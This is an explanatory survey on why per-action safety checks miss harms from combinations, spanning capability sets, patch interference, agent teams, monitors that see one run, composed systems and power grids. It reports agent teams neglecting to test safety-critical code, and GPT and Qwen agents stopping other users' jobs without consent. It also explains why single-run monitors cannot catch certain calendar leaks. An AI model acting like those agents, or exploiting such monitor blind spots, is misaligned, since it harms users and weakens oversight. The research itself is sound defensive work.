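Spera also suggests listing every minimal unsafe set in advance, meaning every unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. A later check would then only have to look for these sets among the team's capabilities. But the list can be very long. If a forbidden outcome requires 20 ingredients, and each has its own pair of tools, either of which can supply it, then the 40 tools form 2²⁰, or more than a million, minimal unsafe sets.

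Two of Spera's other mathematical claims are wrong or very probably wrong. One is that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would make it as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. But the definition provides a fast method, which is to compute the closure of the set and then compute it again with each member left out in turn. For ten capabilities, that takes 11 closures. The claim could be true only if all the problems in that class also had fast methods, which most computer scientists doubt.

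The other claim is that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The three-point example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to an empty set yields one new capability, but adding it to {u₁} yields two, u₂ and f. So a safeguard can't evaluate a new permission without information about what the other agents can already do. Neither error affects the theorem about unions.

### How common joint preconditions are

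Spera found joint preconditions in 42.6% of 900 records of tasks that used several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. The share was 47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second. An automated rule identified the preconditions in the first benchmark, and two people who labelled a tenth of the records by hand largely agreed with each other. The second benchmark came with its own labels.

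The figure measures how often tools depend on one another, not how often they cause harm. Most joint preconditions are probably harmless, as when a travel agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. But the figure suggests that a map with only one-to-one links would be incomplete for many ordinary tasks.

The closure, like a dependency graph, is only as complete as what people have recorded, and an agent that can write and run its own programs can create new combinations faster than anyone can list them.

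Spera acknowledges that logicians have long known of this effect and that security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine harmless permissions. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, an established language for database rules, so known Datalog methods can update the results after a small change without starting again. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and reports that a provisional patent covers the method, so there is a commercial interest in presenting it as new and necessary.

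### The outages of November 2026

Security patches can also interfere with one another when an organisation installs many at once. Some officials and banks have linked a series of American outages in November 2026 to hurried patches for flaws that AI models had found. Customers of several large banks had trouble using their accounts, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide, and an internal network at the National Security Agency went down.

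The public statements differ in how directly they blame patches:

- JPMorgan Chase attributed its problems to an internal software bug, and the FAA to a flood of traffic that destabilised old equipment, according to Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*.
- Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave "98 percent certainty" that there had been no cyberattack, and said that new technology had overwhelmed very old computers, as Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, reports.
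- A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked badly installed patches to both the NSA outage and the bank outages, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*.
- Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on 24 November that AI-related security patching was causing the recent banking glitches, as Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports.

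Moynihan's statement is the best evidence about the banks, because he heads one that was affected. The evidence about the NSA is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *Washington Sun* story in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress the same thing. The fact-checking site Crosscheck, in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), rated that story misleading because it conflicted with public explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. It did so six days before Moynihan spoke.

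Commentators from outside the affected organisations went further. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch touches, which describes a local check well. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. But Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and were ordinary cascading failures.

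None of these accounts identifies a particular patch or establishes whether an AI agent wrote or installed one. They also don't establish whether each patch had passed a test, or whether several patches interfered with each other or one faulty patch was enough. The timing could be partly a coincidence. Walker reports that the outage tracker Downdetector received nearly six million American problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but counted three major outages in 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

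We have good reason to expect such interference as the number of patches grows. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. The number of fixes grew about eightfold, while the number of possible pairs grew about 68-fold, from about 14,000 to 980,000. The two fixes in most pairs are unrelated, and no customer needs every fix, but testing each fix alone doesn't show whether any two interfere.

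### Teams in which nobody tests the whole product

When agents divide up a task, each may check its own part and leave the whole to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. The manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder. In the basic team, the agents couldn't message one another directly.

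One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which one to give up.

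Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or even from tests of a team on another task.

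Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a language model to check the agents' transcripts for whether anyone had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents, which scored 24.1 points higher on average. The difference shrank to 3.9 points after adjustment for these behaviours. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap. The behaviours weren't randomly assigned, so these figures show an association but don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

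They also tried several remedies. These are the average gains in safety over the basic team, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

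The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could edit anyone's code. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The specification seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious, because the team didn't test the program or notice harm more often with it. That may be why combining it with a safety lead worked best.

Having another agent approve each coder's part didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system was also unreliable.

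The safety score isn't enough to judge which program was better, because a program that treated every patient would score perfectly but exceed the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because that agent saw the whole problem. The agents' tendency to stay within their assigned parts is usually desirable, since an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission can also do harm.

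### Separate agents for separate users

Srinivasan's agents shared a goal, but agents that work for different people may compete. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) created 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. They compared one coordinator serving all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results for two Claude models as a share of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, it gives the share of urgent patients who were booked in time without another patient permanently losing an appointment.

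| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for releasing code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In one computing scenario, four researchers had jobs that together needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), but they could use only 100 million. Any one job could fit within the limit, so a check of that job alone would pass. The problem was deciding which jobs to leave out. Separate agents often used tokens on work they never finished, and larger teams did less. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

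The GPT and Qwen agents interfered with competitors by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a safeguard that checked only the group's total would allow it.

Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, by contrast, the agents' main problem was failing to act on facts they had. When a patient's details were spread over several calls, Opus 5's team missed some cases, and in 80% of those, some agent had all the facts by the end but hadn't booked the patient. Stricter instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from relatives raised the team's success from 71% to 95%.

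The last group of scenarios had the same timing problem as the database. Personal assistants filled a shared food order or travel booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. In at least 94% of the team's completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of them. Across the four models tested, agents honoured 56% to 68% of the requests they received in time and 19% to 36% of the others.

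Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with a rule that blocked an agent from checking out while it had unread messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns met the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Letting only one agent check out raised the rate to only 47%, probably because that agent could still place the order before reading its messages.

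## Which violations cannot be seen in any single run?

A complete record of one run would show any of the harms described so far, such as two copies of the database down at once or a queue that never empties. Some requirements can't be checked from such a record, because whether a run breaks them depends on what happens in other runs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes properties of a single run from relational properties, which depend on several runs together. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a property of a single run, since a record of that run is enough to check it. "The average response takes at most one second across all runs" is a relational property. Suppose a shop's program processes ten payments, each in a separate run, and one takes five seconds. If the other nine take 0.5 seconds each, the average is 0.95 seconds and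 the program meets the requirement. If they take 0.6 seconds each, the average is 1.04 seconds and it doesn't, although the slow run is the same in both cases.

Many rules about secrets are relational, meaning that they compare runs with one another. Noninterference, the best known, requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. Testing it means comparing a run with another that leaves out those actions. Some rules involve more than two runs. If a system splits a password into three parts and outputs one part per run, any two runs are harmless, but three can reveal the password.

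Engineers can check a two-run property by treating two copies of the system as one larger system, whose runs are pairs of runs of the original. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works for any fixed number of runs, provided that a violation always shows within a finite part of them. But a second copy squares the number of joint states, which takes the shop with six services from a million states to a trillion.

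### A calendar that gives away a secret

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this idea to AI agents. Their main example is an assistant that has to find a time for a team meeting. It may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. It can read the whole calendar, including the reasons. Two of its runs might look like this:

| | Run A | Run B |
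|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Neither offer is wrong, because the user is free in both slots. But the choice depends on the hidden reason, so a colleague who knows the pattern can infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

To state the rule exactly, let D(t) be the information that the assistant may use in run t, which here is the list of free slots. Let α(t) be the part of its message that matters to the policy, such as the slots it offers and any reason it gives. For any two runs t and t′ of the same task, the rule is:

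If D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′).

The shop agent that delays restarts while a particular large customer is buying breaks the same kind of rule. It is allowed to time restarts by how busy the payment system is, but not by who is buying.

### Why one run can't reveal the leak

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, cannot detect any violation of this rule. For any possible run, a system that could produce only that run would follow the rule, because it would have no other run that could disclose something different. Flagging the run would be a false alarm on that system, so the monitor can't flag any run.

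In the example, a harmless assistant that always offers the later slot would also produce run B. A monitor has no grounds to block one assistant and allow the other, even if it can read the hidden reason, and no matter how capable its model is.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, the monitor has a record of one run but can't work out what the agent would have done in another situation. A monitor that could analyse the agent's program might be able to work this out.

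Second, the policy lets the assistant choose which free slot to offer. If the policy also required it to offer the earliest one, offering slot 11 while slot 10 was free would be a violation visible in that single run, and a local check could catch it.

Third, the monitor must never raise a false alarm, which few real safeguards achieve. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how much a monitor can detect without this assumption. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the leaks that the monitor blocks and the harmless runs that it approves, so guessing scores 50%. For any monitor that sees one run,

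balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the records of leaking and harmless runs differ. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce each record equally often, and 1 if they have no records in common. Suppose harmless assistants offer slot 11 in 30% of runs and leaking ones in 50%, and both otherwise offer slot 10. TV is then 0.2, so no monitor can score above 60%. A monitor can reach 60% by blocking every offer of slot 11, which stops half of the leaks but also 30% of the harmless offers.

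Language models often fall well short of this limit. Xu tested nine of them as monitors of a service that holds several customers' data, where a leak meant showing one customer another's details. When the leaked value looked just like the customer's own, all nine scored at about chance, as the formula requires. When the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every leak, but the models averaged 60.9%. In a further test, telling the models to check the value's type raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

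Xu also tested what helps when a single run shows nothing:

| What the models received | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions to imagine a second run and compare | 50.4% |
| The customer's true value, but no rule for comparing it | 68.2% |
| A second run that had actually taken place, and a comparison rule | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value and a comparison rule | 100% |

The imagined second run matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, so a safeguard can't replace a missing second run by having a model analyze the first one further.

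### When the agent makes random choices

A language model may offer different slots in two identical situations, so a difference between two runs no longer proves a leak. The rule must instead require that, given the same free slots, the hidden reason does not change the probability of any offer.

No finite number of runs can settle this with certainty. Pandey and colleagues note that for any sample, there is a harmless agent and a leaking agent whose probabilities are too close to distinguish reliably from that sample. According to Xu, detecting a difference of ε in the probabilities takes on the order of 1/ε² runs in each situation. If the assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of runs with an ordinary meeting and 60% of runs with an interview, detecting the difference takes hundreds of runs at most. If the interview figure is 51%, it takes around 10,000.

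Larger differences can be detected with far fewer runs. In Xu's customer service setting, each field had four possible values. A comparison of k repeated runs, each with different data from other customers, misses a leak only if all k show the same value. The chance of this is (1/4)^(k−1), or 25% for two runs. With no false alarms, balanced accuracy for two runs is therefore (75% + 100%)/2 = 87.5%. The models came close to the calculated values, with 88.4% for two runs and 99.3% for four.

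These figures come from comparing only the field the customer asked about. This method caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies, because ordinary rewording counts as a difference.

Xu gives a formula for this trade-off. If P is the share of leaks that occur in the parts of the reply being compared, and β is the probability that none of those parts changes harmlessly between runs, then

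balanced accuracy = (1 + P·β)/2.

Suppose a reply has 20 parts, each equally likely to carry the leak and each with a 10% chance of a harmless change. Comparing all 20 parts gives the right verdict 56% of the time, and comparing nine or ten, the best number, raises that only to 59%. If the chance of a harmless change falls to 1%, comparing all 20 is right 91% of the time. An operator can move towards that lower rate of harmless changes by comparing meanings, such as the slot offered, instead of exact wording.

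### Nine models judge the same two runs

Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models the calendar example and asked them to approve or block each step. Each model had 30 trials, three for each of ten versions of the scenario. The same models also judged the two runs together.

| Test | Eight of the models | The ninth |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking runs, judged step by step | blocked in 0 of 30 trials | Kimi-K2.6 blocked in 3 |
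| Both runs shown together | flagged in 30 of 30 | Llama-4-Maverick flagged in 17 |

Kimi's three blocks are weak evidence that it noticed the leak, since it also blocked a step in one of 30 harmless trials. All nine models blocked the obvious violation of forwarding information to an outsider in every trial, so they weren't simply approving everything.

The step-by-step result is close to what the theorem predicts. The comparison is evidence that most current models can detect the leak when given both runs, though Llama's result shows that having both isn't always enough. Three repetitions at the least random setting mostly measure consistency, so each row is closer to ten independent tests than to 30. Pandey and colleagues also don't report how often the models flagged harmless pairs, which an operator would need to know before using the models to compare runs.

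They then considered six published safeguards for agents, sorting violations into eight classes. The two strongest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, label sensitive data and track where it goes. By design, these two could cover seven classes, though one of them only with some false alarms. None of the six covers the calendar leak, because none compares runs. Data labels don't help, because the secret influenced only which free slot the assistant chose, and the message contains only that slot, which the assistant may share.

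Pandey and colleagues rated these safeguards from their published designs, without running them. Software errors could make the real coverage worse than rated. But by the theorem, the safeguards could do better than rated on the calendar leak only if they compared runs or raised false alarms.

### Does a current agent leak in this way?

The theorem doesn't show that agents actually leak secrets through such choices. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on pairs of calendars with the same free slots but different hidden reasons for the busy times. They found no leak in 80 trials, so the true rate is at most 3.7%, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, an assistant that arranged 1,000 meetings would leak something in about 37 of them.

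The researchers' first analysis reported a leak, and repeating it gave the same result. When they read the messages, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. The software had counted a word that happened to vary with the phrasing.

Xu had a similar problem. Two leading language models approved an early version of the customer-service test, but the leaked value was larger or later than the customer's own in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could have used this pattern to guess correctly from a single run. Fixing the flaw invalidated three of Xu's findings. Comparing runs can therefore give convincing but wrong results if the runs differ in some way besides the secret.

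The calendar tasks were synthetic, and the formal models were small enough for Pandey and colleagues to check every possibility. These limits don't weaken the proof, but they leave open how often agents leak like this in realistic work with many tools.

Setting the policy is also difficult, because people have to decide what belongs in D and α. The theorem holds for every choice that leaves the agent some freedom, but a poor choice makes the comparison flag harmless differences or miss real leaks. For example, if α includes only the slots offered, the comparison would miss it if the assistant revealed the interview through its tone.

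*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) instead compares the agent with a reference system and defines the agent as secure if it leaks nothing that the reference system couldn't also leak. For example, a password checker has to reveal whether a guess is right. If an attacker plants an instruction that makes an agent send the password as well, the agent reveals more than the checker does.

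For this comparison, the attacker's guess has to be fixed before anyone knows the passwords. Otherwise, for any two passwords, someone could pick a guess that tells them apart, and the checker would seem to leak as much as the agent. Comparing the agent with a reference system avoids listing every permitted disclosure, but someone still has to build a suitable reference system.

### Disclosures that add up within one run

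A violation that involves several actions may still be visible in one run. In another test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent could share calendar details up to a total that the user had agreed to. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but together they could exceed the total. They ran the agent, a copy of Qwen3-30B, 60 times with each of three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
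|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the purpose of the task | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up everything disclosed so far | 0 of 60 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The third safeguard worked because it kept a running total, and it blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A second agent, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a safeguard, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

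*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complicated case of this kind. An agent that plans medical evacuations obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds a note about ammunition to the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step is permissible alone, but together they misuse the medical emblem.

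A single record contains all the evidence, so a monitor can refuse the crossing if it stores the marking and has access to the note and the aircraft's location. In the paper's simulations, an agent that wasn't told about the policy broke the rules in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. The same kind of memory would not expose the calendar leak, because no single run contains anything wrong.

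### Secure components that leak when connected

Operators who prove that each component keeps its secrets may still need to compare runs of the whole system. Daryl McCullough examined why in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, give an example with two machines in the 1996 report *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*.

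Machine A sends and receives secret messages. At some point it sends a stop signal, then publicly announces whether the number of secret messages before the signal was odd or even. Because A can send an extra secret message at any time, an announcement of "odd" reveals nothing about how many it received. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it. Each machine is secure by itself, in the sense that any public announcement is compatible with any secret input.

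Suppose an agent connects them, so that each machine's secret messages go to the other and A's stop signal goes to B. Every message between them raises both counts by one. If nobody outside sends a secret message, A and B always make the same announcement. So if A announces "odd" and B announces "even", an observer knows that someone outside has sent at least one secret message.

A single connection can also expose an entire secret. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, describes a device that encrypts two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂, with a random bit R. It publishes

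L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R,

where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secrets are, so it reveals nothing. The device also sends R through a secret output, so that the intended recipient can decrypt the message. If an agent connects that output to the second input, H₂ equals R. The two copies of R cancel and L equals H₁, so the device publishes the first secret. The device itself hasn't changed, and testing it alone would find no fault.

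Assume-guarantee proofs don't automatically prevent violations that cannot be seen in any single run. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains that Abadi and Lamport's composition rule covers properties of single runs, but the security properties broken by these violations require that other runs be possible too.

Both examples involve feedback, in which a component's output can affect its own input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting components without feedback preserves noninterference. McLean identifies four security properties that hold for a combined system when one system feeds another and both have the property, but only two of these are guaranteed to hold with feedback. Agents that send each other messages have feedback by default.

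A stricter requirement on each component can solve the problem. Brackin and colleagues use one called restrictiveness, under which secret inputs can't change any part of a component's state that affects its public behaviour. Machine B is not restrictive, because a secret message just before the stop signal changes its announcement from odd to even or from even to odd. If every component is restrictive, any system built by connecting them is restrictive too. But the requirement rules out machines such as A and B even if they would only ever run separately.

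Even removing behaviour can break a relational property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Since 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is, the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. If an agent deletes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret, although it does nothing that it couldn't do before. A safeguard that approves edits because they only restrict a program works for any property of a single run, but it would miss this leak. Removing runs can't break the calendar rule, since it can't create a new pair of runs that violates the rule.

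### Three ways to detect a leak, and one way to prevent it

Pandey and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to detect leaks like the one in the calendar has three options:

- **Accept false alarms.** A monitor could block every offer that the assistant makes after reading why its user is busy. That would stop the leak, along with nearly every useful offer.
- **Audit the agent offline.** Testers can give it many calendars that differ only in the hidden reasons, as in the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result applies to the model and situations they tested, so a new version of the model needs a new audit.
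- **Compare runs during use.** A safeguard can repeat each request with the hidden reasons changed and compare the offers before sending one. This takes extra computation, and the agent must be able to rehearse the task without sending messages or changing anything real.

The third option suits a calendar assistant better than an agent that restarts services, because an operator can't restart a live service twice from the same starting point. A simulation could provide the second run, but a difference between the two runs might come from the simulation.

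Withholding the unauthorised information prevents the violation, so there is no need to detect it. If the assistant receives only a list of free and busy slots, the calendars in runs A and B look identical to it. Its offers may still vary at random, but they can't depend on the interview. A safeguard then only has to check what information reaches the assistant, not compare its choices across runs.

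Withholding the reasons makes the assistant less useful. It can't offer to move an unimportant meeting, for example, or leave its user time to recover after a difficult one. Pandey and colleagues suggest that if the assistant needs the reasons for other work, a separate run should write the outgoing message from the authorised information alone. That run must not receive the secret by another route, since an assistant whose calendar omits the reasons could still learn of the interview from an invitation in its user's email.

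## Can a system be built so that a local check is enough?

A local check is enough for a calendar assistant that receives only free and busy slots. Designers can similarly change other systems to remove the ways harm would get past a local check. These changes usually require spare capacity, slow the system down, or both.

### Dividing a power grid into blocks

Suppose a single line joins two rings of ten lines each, and one line in the left ring trips. The flow on each of the other nine lines in that ring changes by the amount the failed line carried, while the flows in the right ring stay the same.

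The joining line always carries exactly what the right ring lacks. If the right ring uses 0.5 units more than it produces, 0.5 units must arrive over that line both before and after the failure. Every node in the right ring then has the same supply and demand as before. The flow equations have only one solution for given supplies and demands, so every flow in the right ring stays the same.

In *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2020) prove this for any grid. A block is a set of lines in which any two lie on a common loop that visits no node twice. A bridge is a line that lies on no loop, so losing it splits the grid. If an outage leaves the grid connected, flows change only in the blocks that contain the lost lines, so every outage distribution factor between blocks is zero.

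A safeguard can therefore check a block instead of a radius. Before an agent takes a line out of service, the safeguard confirms that the line's block stays connected and that the remaining lines in it stay within their ratings. Checking a smaller area is generally not enough. Guo and colleagues show that if reactances vary slightly at random, as they would from manufacturing errors, losing one line changes the flow on every other line in its block with probability 1.

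Agents in separate blocks can also work at the same time. If each agent's outage leaves its own block connected, the whole grid stays connected and neither outage affects the other agent's block. Two agents in the same block still need a joint check.

Losing lines can only split blocks, but adding a line can merge them. A second line between the two rings would create one block of 22 lines, and a failure in the left ring could then overload the right one. An agent that connects a line therefore needs an up-to-date map of the blocks, which a program can compute in time proportional to the size of the grid.

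The theorem uses the simplified flow equations, which leave out changes in voltage. It would not have ruled out the Iberian collapse, in which high voltage disconnected one generator after another.

### When the bridge fails

If the line between the two rings trips, the left ring has 0.5 units too much power and the right ring has 0.5 too little. Generators or customers in each ring have to adjust, and the effect on the lines depends on where those generators or customers are.

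If a battery at the right-hand end of the bridge supplies the missing 0.5 units, no flow in the right ring changes. If a generator on the opposite side of the ring supplies them instead, 0.25 units travel each way round, changing the flow on each of the ten lines by that amount. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part II* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule. When generators and customers share an imbalance in fixed proportions, flows can change only on lines that lie on a path from the lost bridge to a node that helps restore the balance, counting only paths that visit no node twice.

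In practice, many nodes usually share the imbalance, so losing a bridge affects almost everything. Guo and colleagues simulated this on a standard 118-node test grid where every node shared the imbalance, and nearly every remaining line was affected. When they repeated their outage calculations with the full alternating-current equations, the effects of ordinary outages on other blocks were small but not always zero, so a line close to its rating could still trip.

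### The cost of creating blocks

Most grids don't have useful blocks to begin with. Zocca, Liang and colleagues (2021) examined a large set of test grids in *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* and found that nearly all consist of one giant block with single nodes attached to it. In the 118-node grid, the giant block contains 109 nodes.

An operator can create smaller blocks by switching lines off. The method that Zocca and colleagues propose first looks for groups of nodes with little power flowing between them. It then keeps just enough of the lines between groups to connect them without a loop, choosing the lines that leave the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load. These are their best results when they divided each grid's giant block into at least four parts:

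| Test grid | Lines switched off | Highest load before | Highest load after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 3 (6.5%) | 100% of capacity | 83% |
| 57 nodes | 14 (17.5%) | 94% | 92% |
| 73 nodes | 6 (5%) | 63% | 72% |
| 118 nodes | 10 (5.4%) | 100% | 100.4% |
| 200 nodes | 12 (4.9%) | 71% | 59% |
| 300 nodes | 14 (3.4%) | 100% | 106% |

The highest load sometimes falls because some of the lines had allowed power to flow along routes that overloaded others. Witthaut and Timme found the same effect when they stopped cascades by switching off a second line.

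Dividing a grid into too many parts can overload its lines. Using a faster version of the method, Zocca and colleagues split a Polish grid of 2,737 nodes into three large parts by switching off 135 lines, which left the highest line load at 96% of capacity. Creating a fourth part required switching off another 33 lines, which raised the highest load to 264% and overloaded 13 lines.

The design also conflicts with the usual reason for having several lines between regions, which is to keep the regions connected if one line fails. *An Integrated Approach for Failure Mitigation & Localization in Power Systems* (2020) argues that these spare connections also let failures spread more widely.

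*Fast-timescale Line Failure Control in Power Systems* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller meant to reduce the harm from losing a bridge by adjusting generators and flexible demand within minutes. After a failure, it searches for a new balance that keeps every line within its limit and changes supply and demand only in the areas where lines were lost. If a bridge fails, those are the areas at its two ends. If no such balance exists, some of the controller's internal values grow without limit, so the local method can detect when it isn't enough. An alarm on those values can alert the operator to involve more areas or disconnect some customers, although a sensitive alarm will sometimes go off unnecessarily.

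They tested this on a Polish grid that they had divided into four areas by switching off 78 lines. With line capacities cut to 70% of normal, the controller needed only one area to deal with 87% of single-line failures, and all four to deal with 3%. The worst failure left about 3% of demand unmet. The design also did better than conventional control on the 118-node grid, but the conventional controller ran on the original grid with all its lines, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the blocks from that of the controller. The simulations also assumed that each controller reached its new balance, so they leave out what happens before then.

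### Stopping failures with extra lines

Blocks reduce the number of connections between regions. Kaiser, Latora and Witthaut (2020) prove in *Inhibiting failure spreading in complex networks* that adding connections in the right pattern can also keep a failure out of the neighbouring region. They call this pattern a network isolator.

The simplest example has two border nodes on the left, a₁ and a₂, and two on the right, b₁ and b₂. Four identical lines join each left node to each right node. If every line has a reactance of 1, the flow on it is the difference between the phase angles at its ends. The total flow into b₁ is

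(θ(a₁) − θ(b₁)) + (θ(a₂) − θ(b₁)) = θ(a₁) + θ(a₂) − 2θ(b₁).

The formula for b₂ has the same form, so the left side affects the right only through the sum θ(a₁) + θ(a₂). If a failure on the left raises θ(a₁) and lowers θ(a₂) by the same amount, the angles on the right don't change. If the sum changes, all the angles on the right shift by the same amount, so the flows there still don't change.

The lines need not be equally strong. Their strengths form a table with a row for each left node and a column for each right node, and the theorem holds if every row is a multiple of the same row. Mathematicians call such a table a matrix of rank 1.

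The four connecting lines don't have this protection. Suppose the angles are 5 and 3 on the left and 1 at b₁. The two lines into b₁ then carry 4 and 2. If a failure changes the left angles to 7 and 1, the lines carry 6 and 0. Node b₁ still receives 6 in total, but the first line carries 50% more and may trip. Losing that line would also break the pattern. A safeguard for the left region must therefore check the connecting lines as well, but it can ignore everything beyond them.

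Kaiser and colleagues simulated a failure in western Norway that spread through the Scandinavian grid. When they added an isolator in Norway to the model, the cascade stayed in the west. Building the isolator would mean reconstructing two substations so that each acts as two nodes, and adding a double-circuit overhead line with carefully chosen electrical properties. The regions stay connected, but the operator has to pay for construction. If the properties are slightly wrong, some of the failure's effect gets through. Some also got through an isolator in the British grid when they simulated it with the full alternating-current equations, although flows in the protected part changed much less than without the isolator.

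### Turning a shared limit into separate budgets

Many limits in software apply to a total, such as the 100 requests a second that payment can answer. The contracts that let checkout and orders send at most 50 each split this total into two budgets. Five agents with a budget of 20 each can't exceed the total either, and each can check its own budget without any information about the others. However, fixed budgets can leave capacity unused. If one agent needs to send 35 requests a second and the other four need to send 5 each, they need only 55 in total. The check still limits the first agent to 20, so payment handles 40 requests a second when it could handle 100.

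*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) shows how to move budgets safely. In its example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 in total. If each base agrees to keep at least 50, it can send away 30 without asking the other.

If the first base needs to send away 35 aircraft, it must lower its minimum to 45, but only after the other base has raised its own to 55. The minimums then briefly add up to 105, which is stricter than necessary but safe. In the opposite order they would add up to 95, and the bases could together keep too few aircraft. If the message confirming the increase gets lost, five aircraft stay on the ground unnecessarily, but the rule still holds.

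Databases use the same idea. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) treats the distance between a number and its limit as a supply of rights to change that number. A stock of 40 items that must not fall below 10 gives 30 rights, each allowing the removal of one item, and three copies of the database can hold 10 rights each. A copy that runs out must refuse further removals or obtain rights from another copy.

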